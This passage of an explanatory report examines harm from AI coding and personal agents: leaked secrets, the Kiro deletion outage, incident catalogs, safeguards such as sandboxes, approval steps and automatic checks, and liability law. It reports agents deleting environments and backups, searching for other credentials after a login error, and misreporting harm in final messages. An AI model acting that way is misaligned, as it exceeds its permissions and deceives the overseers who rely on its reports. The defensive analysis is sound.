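The kind of project probably matters as well. Eight of the ten fastest-growing types of leaked secret were for AI services. People building AI applications need more of those keys than people maintaining old libraries, and they may also be more likely to use Claude Code. They could leak more keys than average even if they wrote every line themselves.

Users' experience may also explain the falling leak rate, which GitGuardian links to the release of the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September. Monthly Claude Code commits grew from 22 in January to 2.16 million in December, so most people using the tool at the end of the year had not used it at the start. A better model, more careful users or both could have caused the decline.

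A fairer comparison would look at human and agent commits in the same projects over the same period. GitGuardian does not describe matching commits this way. *Agent or Human?* (2026), a study of how to recognize agents' commits, does match them, because people's own commits may have changed since AI assistants arrived, but it measures the style and content of commits rather than leaked secrets.

### Leak rate and volume

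The number of leaked secrets depends on how many commits people make and how often a commit contains one. GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets in 2025, 34% more than in 2024, but commits grew even faster. In the table below, the 2024 totals for commits and secrets are calculated from the company's growth rates.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public commits | 1.36 billion | 1.94 billion | +43% |
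| New secrets | 21.4 million | 28.65 million | +34% |
| Secrets per 1,000 commits | 15.7 | 14.8 | −6% |
| Active developers | 17.1 million | 22.8 million | +33% |
| Commits per developer | 80 | 85 | +7% |

The average commit was slightly less likely to leak a secret in 2025 than in 2024, so leaks increased only because there were more commits. Most of the additional commits came from new developers rather than existing ones.

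Claude Code's higher leak rate explains very little of the increase. Its commits leaked about 258,000 secrets, 0.9% of the total. At the average rate, they would have leaked about 115,000. The difference of 143,000 is about 2% of the year's 7.3 million increase. Commits from other tools and unmarked commits would add an unknown amount.

Even if agents leak secrets no more often per commit than people do, they could cause many more leaks by increasing the number of commits. Suppose the booking site's developer makes 200 commits a year and 1.5% of them expose a secret, which is three leaks. With an agent, the same developer makes 600 commits. That means nine leaks at the human rate of 1.5%, or 19 at the agent's rate of 3.2%. Reducing the agent's rate to the human level would prevent ten leaks but still leave three times as many as before. The trade may look reasonable if the developer gets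 three times as much done, but the client whose password is in one of the commits gets none of that benefit.

GitGuardian cites GitHub's finding that 80% of new developers use Copilot in their first week. If many of them started programming because of AI tools, the tools also indirectly caused some of the leaks attributed to humans. But plenty of them might have learned to program anyway, and nobody has measured how many.

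### The Kiro outage

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that AWS had suffered a 13-hour interruption the previous December after engineers let Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, make changes. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the report, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. They said Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". AWS treated the agent as an extension of the engineer and gave it the same permissions. The change didn't need another person's approval, as changes normally do.

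Amazon replied publicly that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action. It said the interruption affected one region of one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, and that no customers had inquired about it. According to The Decoder, Amazon also called AI's involvement a coincidence.

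In its reply, Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment, so the two accounts are compatible. An agent chose a drastic action, and excessive permissions let it succeed. An engineer with those permissions could have done the same thing, as Amazon says, but Amazon gives no evidence that one would have. It also hasn't published the internal review or a record of what Kiro was working on.

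Amazon later required peer review for production access, which The Decoder suggests undermined the company's explanation. The requirement seems to be weak evidence against that explanation, because adding a second reviewer is sensible whether an engineer or an agent made the mistake.

Wang and colleagues tried to replicate the deletion, but it didn't happen in any of 30 repeated runs with one current model. This doesn't rule out Kiro as the cause. The true deletion rate could still be as high as about 11%, and the researchers had to guess most of what led up to the deletion because public reports omit it.

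The Financial Times also reported a second incident, involving Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. The denial applied only to AWS, which a casual reader could easily have missed.

A similar dispute followed in March over outages in Amazon's online store. Nolan reports that an internal document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone removed the reference to AI before a meeting about them. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that its cause was unrelated to AI. But by Amazon's own account, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. The wiki could have misled a person too, but the tool was clearly part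 of what happened.

Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to blame "user error". The newspaper's anonymous sources may have had grievances. Neither account is strong evidence of whether an engineer working alone would have made the same choice.

### Client notes on GitHub

Sometimes it isn't clear whether an agent took the harmful step. On March 28, 2026, the security company CybelAngel found a public GitHub repository with 880 files of notes belonging to a senior consultant at a French technology firm. Some recorded meetings with named client companies, including a January session with an executive about strategy and investment priorities. CybelAngel's *How an AI Tool Pushed Client Strategy Notes to GitHub* reports that the files stayed public for about 48 hours and that CybelAngel sent formal reports to six of its own clients.

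The case for blaming an agent relies mainly on a file called CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code creates to describe a project for its own reference. According to the file, the notes were not in a Git repository and were synced through Apple's iCloud. CybelAngel also found no list of files to keep out of the repository and no add-on that would have sent the notes to GitHub automatically, which suggests that someone or something uploaded them in a hurry.

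This evidence shows that Claude Code had probably worked in the folder, but not who published the folder. The consultant could have asked the agent to back up the notes, or uploaded them by hand afterward. CybelAngel considers both possible and writes that the matter "cannot be confirmed with certainty", although its title states that an AI tool did it. CybelAngel calls the file's statement about Git a striking contradiction, but the statement could have been true when the agent wrote it.

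The agent's saved session or the laptop's command history might settle the question, but CybelAngel describes only what it found in the public repository. The answer makes no practical difference to the client whose plans were online, but anyone counting agent incidents has to include the case, leave it out or add a category for doubtful ones.

### What incident counts leave out

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, collected 487 public records of events involving AI agents and warn against using them to estimate failure rates. That would require the number of tasks agents attempted, which no public source provides. Wang and colleagues' catalog has the same limitation. Its incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, but if agents did ten times as much work in the second period, the number of these incidents per task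 fell.

Even percentages within a catalog can mislead. In Kumar and colleagues' main sample, 54% of records about fully autonomous systems involved actual harm, compared with 8% for simple assistants. This gap doesn't establish that autonomy makes agents several times more dangerous, because most of the assistant records were flaws that researchers had reported before anyone was harmed, while far more of the autonomous ones began with something going wrong in use. The overall share with actual harm also depends heavily on who publishes the records. It rises from 24% to 40% when the ten websites that supplied the most records are left out.

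The catalogs also lack comparable data on human mistakes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents misusing files, 205 of them from GitHub issues. People can complain to a company when its agent deletes a folder, but they usually have no reason to report deleting one themselves. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) also draws on GitHub issues and finds that the most consequential of 547 failures arose during ordinary tasks, not misuse. That agrees with Wang and colleagues' results, but it doesn't show how often people fail at the same tasks.

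METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, selects its cases even more narrowly. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. The list is useful for studying how agents misbehave, but by definition it excludes cases where a person was at fault.

Other databases start from press coverage, which favors dramatic stories and sometimes gets them wrong. Wang and colleagues corrected 76 of 253 incident records, usually to fix a number, a date or a model's name. An agent's own account can also mislead whoever writes the report. In 77 of 136 harmful runs, Gemini 3.5 Flash left the harm out of its final message or denied it.

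A single finding can also look like several pieces of evidence when other sources repeat it. GitGuardian's doubled rate came from one product, Claude Code. SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026) extended it to assistants in general. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, then recorded it in its monitor of AI incidents and hazards. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026) states that AI tools "doubled the rate", a causal claim that GitGuardian's comparison can't support. CybelAngel cites the same statistic as background to its own case. All four sources rely on GitGuardian's data, so they amount to one piece of evidence for the doubled rate.

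Many of the companies that publish this research, including Glow, Apiiro, GitGuardian and CybelAngel, sell protection against the problems they find, and Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer does too. This commercial interest doesn't make their results false, and GitGuardian published the December figures that weaken its own headline claim. Estimates of how much AI adds to the problems also vary widely. Nolan cites Apiiro's finding that developers using AI introduced about ten times as many security issues, and a finding by the code review company CodeRabbit that AI-written code had about 1.7 times as many issues of all kinds. These figures measure different things, so neither confirms the other.

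Hiring developers to do the same tasks as in Wang and colleagues' replications would directly test whether agents are the cause, by showing how often a person asked to fix a search function also wipes the live database. This would cost much more than rerunning the replications on a new model, which Wang and colleagues can do for between $0.54 and $47.

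## Which safeguards keep errors from reaching others?

Most safeguards work the same way whether a person or an agent makes the mistake, so a user can choose them without deciding which is to blame. Knowing where an error could leave the user's control is more helpful, because a safeguard at one point, such as an online account, a public website or a package registry, usually does nothing at the others.

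A written instruction to the agent is the weakest option. The OpenClaw assistant that deleted more than 200 emails had been told only to suggest deletions, but the software lost that instruction. *AI Insider Threat* (McDaniel, 2026) describes prompts as guidance and treats sandboxes and fixed automatic checks as the real boundaries, because they apply whatever the model outputs.

### Sandboxes and separate machines

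A sandbox is an environment where an agent can open only the files and network addresses that someone has allowed. A spare laptop or rented server with its own accounts has much the same effect. If the agent deletes everything it can find, or a malicious package searches the disk for passwords, the damage is limited to what the user put inside.

The main drawback of sandboxing is upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because the user has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. A sandbox can also have a hole nobody knows about. Anthropic and Irregular believed their test machines were offline while the models were attacking real organizations.

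Suppose the booking site's developer runs an agent in a sandbox that contains only the calendar package's project folder and their npm publishing token, so that it can release bug fixes overnight. One night the agent deletes the whole folder, and the developer downloads the project again in ten minutes. The next night the agent tries to fix the time zones, but moves every appointment by an hour and publishes the result. If 1,040 projects depend on the calendar and a tenth of them reinstall their packages before morning, 104 now have the faulty version. The dental clinic may be one of them, and its patients would then arrive at the wrong time.

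The sandbox worked as designed on both nights. It protected the developer's own files, which were the easiest thing to replace, but it couldn't stop someone with a valid token from publishing to npm. If a malicious package got into the sandbox, it could steal the token and publish its own release. The people who download the calendar would be safer if the developer ran the agent without a sandbox and kept the token somewhere the agent couldn't reach, though the developer's laptop would be less safe.

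### Narrow, short-lived credentials

A narrow credential limits what an agent can do with an account, even when the agent misunderstands the task. If PocketOS's domain token had covered only domains, Railway would have refused the deletion. But the user has to find out which permissions each task needs, and some services don't let users restrict permissions that narrowly.

A narrow credential also protects only as long as the agent can't find a broader one. McDaniel points out that an agent with a carefully limited identity can still use keys from settings files, logs and command-line tools where the user is logged in. Anthropic recorded an internal case in which an agent hit a login error and began searching settings files for other tokens instead of asking. A tight limit can therefore lead an agent to look for a way around it, which is a good reason to combine narrow credentials with a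 sandbox that contains no other credentials.

Making credentials expire helps mostly with old leaks. Many of the working credentials that Truffle Security found had been public for years, and a credential that expired after an hour would have been useless for nearly all of that time. But an hour is enough for a fast attacker. In one intrusion, an attacker's agent began taking data within five minutes. Some of its requests failed because they used the wrong version of the service, and Help Net Security reports that the agent corrected them about 28 seconds later.

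### Backups the agent can't delete

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent's credentials can't delete it. One way to arrange this is to send copies to a separate account, using a credential that can add new copies but can't change or remove old ones. The evidence comes from individual cases. At both PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, an agent deleted the backups along with the data, and both recovered only because their hosting companies could retrieve a copy.

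Backups for a small project cost little to store, but the developer has to keep copies for longer than a mistake is likely to go unnoticed, and occasionally try restoring one. Old copies also keep other people's records for longer, so if a customer asks the client to erase their details, those details may still be in last month's backup. Backups don't help once private data has leaked.

### Approval by people

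An approval step pauses the agent before an action and lets the user refuse. It is easy to set up and can in principle cover every action that could affect other people. But how well it works depends on how carefully users check each request, and most of the evidence on that is discouraging.

According to Anthropic, users approved 97% of permission requests as of August 2026, up from 93% in March. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions also start in a mode that skips all permission checks. Nearly half of command-line users had written a standing rule to allow some commands without being asked, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Anthropic published these data, which are its own, to support a change to its product.

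Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, an independent survey of 203 developers. They asked how often developers approved seven kinds of agent action without close review, and 64% often did so for at least one kind. The figure was still 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. A developer can therefore read every line of a fix and still approve the command that publishes it without close review.

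Knowing about the danger didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved something without looking closely, compared with 43% of the rest. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. The adjustment may not have fully accounted for heavy users both hearing more stories and approving more requests. The answers are also self-reported, and the volunteers who gave them don't represent developers in general.

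Fatigue only partly explains why people approve actions they should stop. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who reviewed each action individually stopped 59.6% of the seven. They had little time to get tired, with only 18 requests in a couple of minutes. They probably allowed some of the seven because the actions looked helpful. For example, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight.

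People were more careful when an action was public or permanent. In the same group, 21% approved a public post saying the user was traveling, and 35% approved the permanent deletion of an old timesheet. The participants had nothing real at stake, but a user whose agent asks before every public post would still want an error rate lower than one in five.

Yan also tested standing rules. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They stopped only about 40% of the unrequested actions, probably because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the actions they were asked about. Only "never" reliably stopped actions, and they chose it for 16 rules.

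Asking users for approval less often may help. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes before starting work, compared with 3% of individual requests. This suggests that users read the plans, but it doesn't measure how well they spot danger, since they may reject a plan because they prefer another design. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They recommend that tools make it clearer which actions matter and which can be undone. They also recommend against treating repeated approvals as a settled preference, which is roughly what Claude Code's saved approvals did.

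### Automatic checks

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews risky actions before they run. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway its decision. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

How well the check works depends heavily on the test. In March, Anthropic tried it on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but treated a vague earlier statement from the user as permission.

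*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a much higher miss rate, 81%, when Claude Code was given deliberately ambiguous tasks. Part of the gap arises because the study counted harmful edits to files inside the project, which auto mode lets an agent make without review. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that the check still missed 70% of the harmful actions it was supposed to review. The study tested an early version of auto mode, which Anthropic has since changed.

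| Test | Harmful or unrequested actions | Stopped by people | Stopped by an automatic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, paid testers | One dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions | 13.6% | 89% |
| Anthropic, internal cases | 52 real actions | Not tested | 83% |
| Anthropic, invented data leaks | 1,000 attempts | Not tested | 94% |
| Ji and colleagues | 142 actions in ambiguous tasks | Not tested | 19% |
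| Yan | Seven actions in a simulated day | 59.6% | All seven flagged, after which people stopped 53.9% |

In Yan's study, the automatic reviewer referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved nearly half of them. An automatic check that leaves the decision to the user stops an error only if the user rejects it.

False alarms are the main drawback. Anthropic's check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees. At that rate, an agent that takes 200 actions a day would be wrongly blocked less than once a day on average. In Ji and colleagues' tests, the check wrongly blocked about 20% of harmless actions.

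Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those where users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and people who choose auto mode may do different work, so the comparison is suggestive at best. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests but wants more independent confirmation. He would rather run agents without access to data and tools that could do harm. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

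### Private by default, and scanning before publication

Keeping new repositories and applications private until a person changes the setting would have prevented many of the leaks that Red Access counted. It would have done less in the PixelLeak cases, where the agents deliberately chose a public repository. Preventing those leaks requires checking the destination. Claude Code's auto mode now checks whether a repository is public before it lets an agent send code there. In an internal case Anthropic describes, an agent failed to upload a report to a company drive and then tried to put it on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode blocked it.

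Privacy is somewhat inconvenient for people who want to share their work. It can also make people careless, which may be why GitGuardian found secrets in a larger share of internal repositories than public ones.

Scanning a change for secrets before it becomes public can prevent leaks. A program on the developer's computer can scan before a commit, or GitHub can scan when the commit arrives, a feature it calls push protection. Together AI's scanner found the company's leaked key only after the key was public, too late to prevent the leak.

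GitHub's push protection, which scans for credentials, is on by default but doesn't stop every leak. *500,000 Active Credentials Left Exposed on GitHub* (Arghire, 2026) reports that roughly 200,000 of the working credentials in Truffle Security's count became public after GitHub switched it on. The count excludes leaks the scanner prevented, so it shows that scanning is insufficient but not that it is ineffective. Scanners also miss many ordinary passwords and anything in a screenshot.

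### Publishing without a stored key

Registries can ask for a second proof of identity at login, such as a tap on a physical security key. An automated pipeline can't tap a key, as *Two factor authentication across package registries* (2026) points out, so developers used to give it a long-lived token that skipped the check. The Nx attackers stole a publishing token, and whoever published the unauthorized version of Cline probably did too.

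Trusted publishing removes the need for that token. The developer tells the registry which pipeline may publish a package. When the pipeline runs, it proves its identity and receives a credential that works only for that run. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) announced npm support in July 2025, and PyPI also supports it.

Switching to trusted publishing takes some work. Optimism's *Stop Rotating npm Tokens. Delete Them* describes how one organization moved six packages to it, deleted every stored npm token, and set each package to refuse tokens. Without that last setting, a thief could still have published with a token from a maintainer's laptop.

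Trusted publishing also can't detect an attack on the pipeline itself. In May 2026 a worm got into the pipeline of TanStack, a set of JavaScript packages, and published malicious versions without stealing an npm token. TanStack wrote in its review that trusted publishing has "no per-publish review" (quoted in AppSec Santa, 2026). The malicious packages carried valid proof of where they came from, as LiteLLM's did in October.

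npm's answer is staged publishing, which became generally available in the same month. The pipeline uploads a release to a queue, and nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with a second proof of identity (GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026)). The pipeline can still do everything else unattended. Since September, GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) explains, a pipeline that uses trusted publishing can stage releases by default but can't publish directly unless the maintainer allows it. The maintainer also can't approve a release until npm has scanned it for malware.

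This would solve most of the problem with the sandboxed agent. The developer would delete the npm token and give the agent a credential that can only propose changes to the calendar's repository. The agent could still write the fix overnight. In the morning, the developer would accept the change, the pipeline would build and stage it, and the developer would either approve the release or notice that the sample appointments were an hour off. People waiting for the fix would get it a few hours later. The developer might still approve the release without checking it, and the second login would show only that someone was present.

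### Waiting before installing new versions

If a bad release gets out, downstream users can protect themselves by not installing it immediately. A waiting period, often called a cooldown, makes an update tool ignore any version younger than a set age. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites the security engineer William Woodruff, who examined ten supply chain attacks and found that eight gave attackers a window of less than a week.

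In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of axios, a popular JavaScript package. GitGuardian's *Renovate & Dependabot* reports that Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, was offering a malicious version to public projects within five minutes. During the attack, 895 repositories upgraded to it, and 95 bot-proposed updates were merged automatically. Datadog Security Labs' *Dependency cooldowns* concludes that waiting even one day before installing new versions would have stopped the spread. The same delay would also have blocked both LiteLLM attacks, which lasted only a few hours.

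*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that only 135 of 1,462 popular repositories using Dependabot had adopted a cooldown by the end of April. Most often, they waited seven days after a release before updating. In July, GitHub made three days the default for everyone, which probably increased adoption more than advice would have.

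Waiting delays useful fixes along with malicious code. GitHub's default exempts security updates, but a maintainer may fix a security flaw in an ordinary release without saying so. Another worry is that if everyone waits, nobody will be first to notice a problem. FutureSearch discovered the March attack on LiteLLM because an engineer had installed the bad version. Automatic scanning partly addresses this worry. PyPI's checks took about an hour to remove the package that Claude Mythos 5 published, and the removal did not depend on a complaint.

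GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* acknowledges that delaying updates does little against a patient attacker who plants a backdoor and leaves it alone. Dependabot's cooldown also covers only the updates that Dependabot proposes. An agent that installs a package from the command line bypasses it, so the developer needs to set a delay in npm as well.

### Does this make agents less useful?

People run personal agents to hand over work and stop thinking about it. If the agent can't open the browser, has no keys and asks before doing anything important, the user may reasonably wonder what it is for. A quarter of Claude Code sessions start without permission checks, which suggests that users tend to remove restrictions they find annoying.

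Restrictions don't have to cover everything, though. An agent can rewrite, test and delete files in a sandbox without asking, and stop only before it publishes, releases, contacts someone or permanently deletes shared data. At Anthropic's rate of 0.8% irreversible actions, the user would have one or two such decisions to make in a day of 200 actions. The true number would be somewhat higher because some reversible actions also affect others, such as making a repository public. Even if there were five, considering each carefully would be much easier than approving all 200 actions without much thought.

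Limits may also make people willing to delegate more. Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give their agents more autonomy, and more than half of the answers involved making the agents bounded, observable or reversible.

It's hard to tell which actions affect others. Yan built a program that sorted an agent's tools into categories from their descriptions. In a simulation, it let through 14% of the tools in a category the user had banned and blocked 4% of the tools the user hadn't banned. By its own account, the agent at PocketOS guessed wrong about what its deletion would affect. Controls placed where the harm would occur, such as npm's release queue or a hosting company's delay before deletion, are safer because they work even if the agent and the user both misjudge the action.

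Requiring a user's approval before an agent's work affects others suits coding better than some other uses. A coding agent does most of its work before anything reaches another person, but an assistant that answers email affects someone with nearly every message. Approving each reply would take away much of the benefit. The user could let the assistant send routine replies to people they already write to and save everything else as drafts, but colleagues would still receive an occasional strange email.

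## Who answers to the third parties harmed?

Some errors will get past every safeguard, and anyone harmed who wants compensation will have to find someone the law holds responsible. Suppose the booking site's agent publishes the client's customer table. A swindler finds it, phones one of the customers about her booking and talks her into giving her card number. The customer could consider claims against five defendants.

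| Possible defendant | Reason to hold them responsible | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The developer who ran the agent | They chose the task and gave the agent its access | They may not have foreseen the error and may have little money |
| Their employer, if they have one | Employers generally answer for what employees do as part of their jobs | The employer may argue that the employee was acting privately |
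| The AI company that makes the agent | A safer design might have prevented the error | The customer would have to show what was wrong with the design |
| The hosting provider | It could have added a warning or a delay | It usually just carried out a valid request |
| The swindler | They did the harm on purpose | Nobody may ever find them |

The customer has a contract with the client, but usually none with the developer, the developer's employer or the AI company, so she usually can't sue any of them for breach of contract. To sue them, she has to rely on the duties that people owe to strangers. She never accepted the AI company's terms of use, so any limits on claims in those terms don't bind her. She could instead claim against the client, who might then recover the money from the developer under their contract.

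The most obvious of these duties is to avoid negligence. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper on AI agents and crime, sets out the UK test for negligence: the defendant must have owed the victim a duty of care and breached it, and the breach must have caused harm and loss. People have to guard only against injuries they could reasonably have foreseen. An agent may take hundreds of steps after one instruction, so its user can argue that nobody could have predicted the harmful one. But this argument should weaken as the dangers of agents become better known. After PixelLeak, for example, a user will be less convincing if they claim they couldn't have imagined an agent publishing private files.

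Courts in common-law countries are also often reluctant to award damages for negligence when the loss is purely financial, so a claim by a business that lost only bookings could fail.

### When private use stops being private

Data protection law offers another route, but it doesn't cover everything people do with other people's details. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a household exemption for individuals engaged in purely personal or household activities, so someone can keep friends' addresses and birthdays on a laptop without taking on the duties of a company. The GDPR still applies to companies that provide the tools for these activities.

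The booking site's developer can't use the exemption, because the work is a paid job. Unpaid activity can also fall outside it, as it did for a Swedish churchgoer in a case that predates AI agents.

In 1998 Bodil Lindqvist, who helped prepare people for Communion in her parish, used her home computer to set up web pages for parishioners. The pages described her and 18 colleagues in a mildly humorous way and included some phone numbers and family details. They also mentioned that one colleague had injured her foot and was working part-time. Lindqvist was fined 4,000 Swedish kronor (about €450) and appealed, according to *Judgment of the Court in Case C-101/01* (2003) from the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. The Swedish appeal court then asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the data protection rules of the time.

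The Court of Justice held that Lindqvist's pages didn't count as a purely personal or domestic activity. Out-Law News quotes the court's reasoning that the exemption covers private and family life, which doesn't include publishing data online to "an indefinite number of people." The court held that the foot injury was health data, which has extra protection. It left the Swedish courts to balance Lindqvist's freedom of expression against her colleagues' privacy. The judgment interpreted a 1995 directive that the GDPR has since replaced, but *CJEU, judgment of 6 November 2003, C-101/01, Lindqvist*, a legal commentary, notes that the same reasoning can apply to the current exemption.

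Suppose someone asks a personal agent to turn their contact list into a birthday calendar for the family. The list has 80 names with phone numbers, and a note that one friend is recovering from surgery. The agent puts the calendar on a web page that anyone can open. The exemption probably applied while the list was on the user's laptop, but on Lindqvist's reasoning, it probably stopped applying once the page went online. The user would then need a lawful basis for publishing the details, and the people on the list could claim compensation for harm.

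This example is hypothetical, and it differs from Lindqvist's case in that she meant to publish her pages, while this user wanted a family calendar and may not know that the page is public. A court might decide that only the publication matters, since the friend's surgery is equally visible either way. Or it might decide that the user was still engaged in a household activity and that the AI company was responsible for making the page public by default. A password would have avoided the question, because only the family could then have seen the calendar.

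### The EU's new product liability rules

If a badly designed agent harms a third party in the EU, they may soon be able to claim against the company that makes it. The revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) came into force in December 2024, and according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, member states have until December 9, 2026, to put it into national law. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the company was careless.

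The EU's new product liability rules explicitly treat software as a product. According to *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024), a chart from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the rules cover AI systems and software that runs on a company's servers, but not free and open-source software that people develop or supply noncommercially. The AI company that sells a coding agent could therefore be liable, but the booking site's developer probably wouldn't be under these rules for the free calendar package.

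The kinds of damage covered are much narrower. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* lists death and personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes. Only a natural person, not a company, can claim.

Suppose two sisters share a photo album, and a defective agent run by one of them deletes the photographs the other took. The sister who took them may have a claim even though she didn't run the agent, because she is a private individual who has lost private data. If the agent publishes the photographs instead, she has lost no data and so has no claim under the data-loss rule, even though publication may upset her more. She would have to rely on data protection law or show a psychological injury.

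The rule would have given the car-rental companies in the PocketOS case no claim, because they are businesses and their reservations were professional data. The directive would help someone who lost their holiday pictures, but it doesn't help with most of the harm to third parties in the incidents of 2025 and 2026, because that harm involved leaked secrets or business records.

A directive doesn't normally give one private party a claim against another until a member state turns it into national law, so it matters whether each country meets the deadline. Germany has a law ready. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that from December 9 it will cover apps, software and AI systems and let consumers claim for lost data. Someone harmed in another member state would need to check that country's law.

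The EU had also planned a separate directive on AI liability, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the European Commission announced the proposal's withdrawal in February 2025. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament were divided over whether to revive such rules, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

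### California's AB 316

Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The word "used" means the law covers a person running an agent on a laptop as well as the company that made the agent.

Few defendants seem to have argued that the AI, rather than they, was responsible for the harm. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis written for senators before they voted, reports no known case in which this argument succeeded. Its one example of an attempt involved Air Canada, whose chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline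 to pay $812.02.

AB 316 leaves most other defenses alone. The text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* allows a defendant to present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and how much others were at fault. Business groups had worried that an earlier version might exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved, and the Senate amended the bill to clarify this. The law also doesn't create a new duty, so someone who claims negligence in California still has to prove that the defendant failed to take ordinary care.

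AB 316 bars the defense that "the agent did it by itself", but not the similar defense that "I couldn't have foreseen that the agent would do it". A user can therefore tell a court much the same story, as long as it is about what a careful person would have expected. For example, to sue for defamation in California, Scott Shambaugh would first have to find out who operates the agent that attacked him. The operator couldn't blame the agent, but could argue that nothing in the agent's instructions made such a post likely. Shambaugh could reply that it was careless to let an agent publish about real people without reading its posts.

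### What courts have decided so far

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on harm that someone's personal agent did to a third party. The closest decision is about hacking law. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a web browser with an optional agent that can shop on Amazon's site for its user. Amazon had told Perplexity beforehand that its AI products weren't welcome there, and in March 2026 a court ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of Amazon accounts.

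A federal appeals court lifted that order on August 4, and its decision depended on how Comet works. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the agent sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, but only the user's browser contacts Amazon. The main US hacking law applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without permission. The judges called the agent "a tool, not a person" and concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's site. *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that the appeals court left the ruling in place in September.

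Many coding agents work in a similar way, with a model on a company's servers and commands that run on the user's machine. But *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, warns that the legal result might differ for an agent that contacts other companies' systems directly from its maker's servers. If two people gave the same instruction and a stranger suffered the same harm, the law might then treat the AI company differently depending on where the program ran.

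The judges also said they weren't deciding whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the branch of law that includes negligence. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) welcomes the narrow ruling. In comments on the same article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what the ruling means for users, since Amazon might still pursue them for breaking its terms of service or on other grounds.

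Under the hacking law, perhaps nobody is liable. If an agent breaks into a stranger's system while doing an innocent task, its user may count as having accessed the system, but without intending to. The AI company may not have accessed anything. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, has warned that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

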